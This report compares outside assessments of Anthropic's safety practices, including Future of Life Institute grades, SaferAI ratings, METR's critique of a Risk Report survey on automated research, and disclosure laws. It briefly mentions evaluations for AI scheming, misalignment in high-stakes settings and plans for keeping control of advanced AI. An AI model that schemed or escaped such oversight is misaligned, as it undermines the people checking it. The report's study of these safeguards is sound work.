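Anthropic has ranked first in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the best-known ranking of AI developers' safety practices, but has never scored above a C+. The institute's count of safety papers also put Anthropic ahead of its rivals. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, has placed Anthropic at or near the top. METR, whose staff now work in Anthropic's offices, doesn't rank companies but has reviewed the arguments in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

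### How the institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine, including Anthropic, answered.

Seven outside experts then read the evidence, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Each graded only the areas they knew, from A to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas for the overall score. Every area counts equally, so the ten indicators on sharing information have the same total weight as the four on existential safety.

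The institute also campaigns, and two of the 37 indicators reflect this. One records whether the company filled in the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised. Two indicators have little effect on a grade, but a company that disagreed with the institute about superintelligence would score slightly lower for it.

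### The grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* graded eight companies, and none scored above C+. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D and the other five failed.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition, still the newest it listed in early December, again had no grade above C+. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI has shrunk since the first edition, in which Anthropic was the only company to get a C, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*.

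| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | 0.81 |
| Summer 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | 0.54 |
| Winter 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | 0.36 |
| Summer 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | 0.38 |

Small changes in these scores mean very little. If one of four experts grading an area raises a company from B- to B, the company's overall score rises by about 0.01, which is as much as Anthropic lost between the last two editions. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points but fell from C+ to C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute also added two indicators in 2026 and changed the panel slightly.

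The grades for each area moved more. Each cell below gives the winter 2025 grade, then the summer 2026 grade.

| Area | What the experts look at | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | B, C+ | B, C+ | C+, C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C+, B- | C-, C | C, C |
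| Safety frameworks | Policies such as the RSP | C+, B- | C+, C+ | C+, C |
| Existential safety | Plans for keeping control of advanced AI, and safety research | D, D+ | D, D+ | D, D |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B-, B | C+, C | C-, C- |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, risks, incidents and policy positions | A-, B+ | B, B- | C, B- |

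Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose in the edition after the company withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. One expert wrote that the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. But the new policy also added detail and outside reviews, and the panel as a whole evidently gave those more weight. A rater who valued the RSP mainly for its unconditional promise would have lowered the grade.

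Anthropic's mark for risk assessment fell. Experts praised its tests for scheming and autonomous research but criticised it for having no independent audit and little outside testing. They thought OpenAI tested for a wider range of risks. Anthropic brought in METR's team four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so experts may rate it higher on this point in the next edition.

Some of the panel's judgments have little to do with safety investment as defined here. The experts criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians, and credited its refusal to allow domestic surveillance. These judgments matter a great deal in assessing a company, but they can't be used to measure how many people or chips Anthropic assigns to safety.

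### The question about safety staff

In its survey, the institute asks each company to describe its technical safety teams, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers, counting each person once. Outsiders lack that headcount, which would be a far better basis for estimating the share of staff working on safety than any of the outside counts.

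Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-team and safeguards teams but gave no headcount. Its answer in Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) was the same, including the opening phrase about its origin as a safety research lab. OpenAI also listed teams without headcounts in 2026. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety.

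The survey has no questions about how much money or computing power goes to safety, so the institute couldn't have graded companies on those shares even if all nine had answered in full. Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to hide its headcount, since it has published the share of its research compute that went to safety for a week in July. Perhaps it fears that any number would look small, or that rivals would count more generously.

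### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI scores companies' published safety frameworks on how well they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. In October 2024, after the second version of the RSP came out, it lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, which put the company in the same "weak" category as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI marked Anthropic down for replacing precisely defined thresholds and protections with more qualitative descriptions, which it said made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments.

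The criticism has held up. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's experts still recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Anthropic argues that fixed rules proved too rigid, but outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken a rule flexible enough to fit any model.

By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentages, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These figures predate the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, so they are not a current ranking. Because the scale changed, Anthropic's 35% does not indicate a further fall from 1.9 out of 5.

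The two sets of ratings are not fully independent of each other. The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts gave the grades. If those indicators leave out something important, neither rating will reflect it.

### METR's questions about the Risk Reports

METR's reviews are more in-depth than either set of grades because Anthropic let METR staff see unpublished material. The most detailed criticism concerns the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

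The model had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out several problems with this survey:

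- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. One heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, which could have pushed them towards safer answers, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
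- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR also objected to the logic, arguing that ruling out full automation isn't enough because progress could still speed up dangerously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

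Anthropic, which graders rate best for its safety framework, based an important safety judgement on a small and badly worded questionnaire. This bears on its investment as well as its method, because the company had some 3,000 employees at the time and could have asked 100 researchers instead of 16 with little extra effort.

Anthropic replied in part, answering METR's questions privately, and METR expected it to correct the sentence about the employee who hadn't answered. METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that assumed the correction. Its larger objections remained in both. METR had also suggested tracking the inputs to AI research, such as spending on each. Anthropic's September figures on research compute are roughly that kind of evidence, whether or not METR's advice prompted them.

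Two more reviews followed the August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more private data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, but that statement wasn't about the July models in particular, so it doesn't settle the question.

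The conditions for these reviews improved over the year. Anthropic could veto publication of the spring and October reviews, though it redacted nothing from either. In the spring METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. By November Anthropic had given up the veto and kept only the right to redact, which it used heavily in METR's separate assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research.

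Outside review still depends on someone requesting it. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request an outside review for the August report.

### Why a top grade can go with a falling share

The institute's experts grade companies of every size against the same fixed standards. This is sensible for judging whether a company is safe enough, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's size. But it means the grades can't measure what share of its resources a company spends on safety.

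A company that adds safety staff can run more tests, write longer reports and publish more papers, so its grade will probably rise even if those staff become a smaller share of its workforce.

Anthropic's score in the index rose from 2.13 in December 2024 to 2.66 in summer 2026, while its output of safety papers per employee fell by nearly half over roughly the same period. Both can be right because the score describes what Anthropic does, without adjusting for its size.

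The two kinds of evidence agree better on how Anthropic compares with its rivals. Anthropic wasn't far ahead for its size in counts of papers and staff, and its lead in the grades isn't wide either. OpenAI's progress in the index since 2024 also fits Finke's finding that safety had become a larger part of OpenAI's published research. A score of 2.66 against 2.28 doesn't mean 17% more safety, though, because letter grades can't be compared as ratios the way numbers of staff or chips can.

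The grades also depend on what companies choose to reveal. The institute says it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people into safety and security work would have had little effect on its grades if the company had not made it public. The experts also found that no company had run trials on the latest models to measure how much AI helps people do harm. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had seen worrying results in such trials for biology, but companies get no credit for trials that are unpublished or that used other models.

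Openness can also lower a company's score. One indicator covers serious incidents, so a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds gives the experts more to criticise than one that does not search.

Anthropic still leads when its strong grades for sharing information are left out. Averaging the letter grades for the other five areas gives Anthropic 2.40, OpenAI 1.98 and Google DeepMind 1.80. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is then 0.42 points, compared with 0.45 across all six areas. However, companies' disclosures also affect their grades in the other areas, and reweighting can't remove that effect.

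### What the law makes developers disclose

The two main sets of rules that apply to Anthropic don't require it to disclose its safety staffing and spending, even if raters can't obtain those figures any other way.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains very large models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, how it protects its model weights, and how it oversees these practices. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks of its internal model use. It may redact trade secrets.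 Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is on Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, is meant to comply with SB 53. A company can comply fully with that law without disclosing how many safety researchers it has.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and report serious incidents. The code addresses safety investment more directly than SB 53 does. It requires a company's management to ensure that the people responsible for the largest risks have enough staff, money and computing power, but it sets no minimum and doesn't require the company to publish the amounts.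 The code's documentation form has an entry for the compute used to train a model, which the AI Office can request, but no equivalent entry for safety research.

Auditors may soon be able to fill part of this gap. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to payroll and compute records could confirm within a few days what share of a developer's resources goes to safety, if the terms of the audit included the question.
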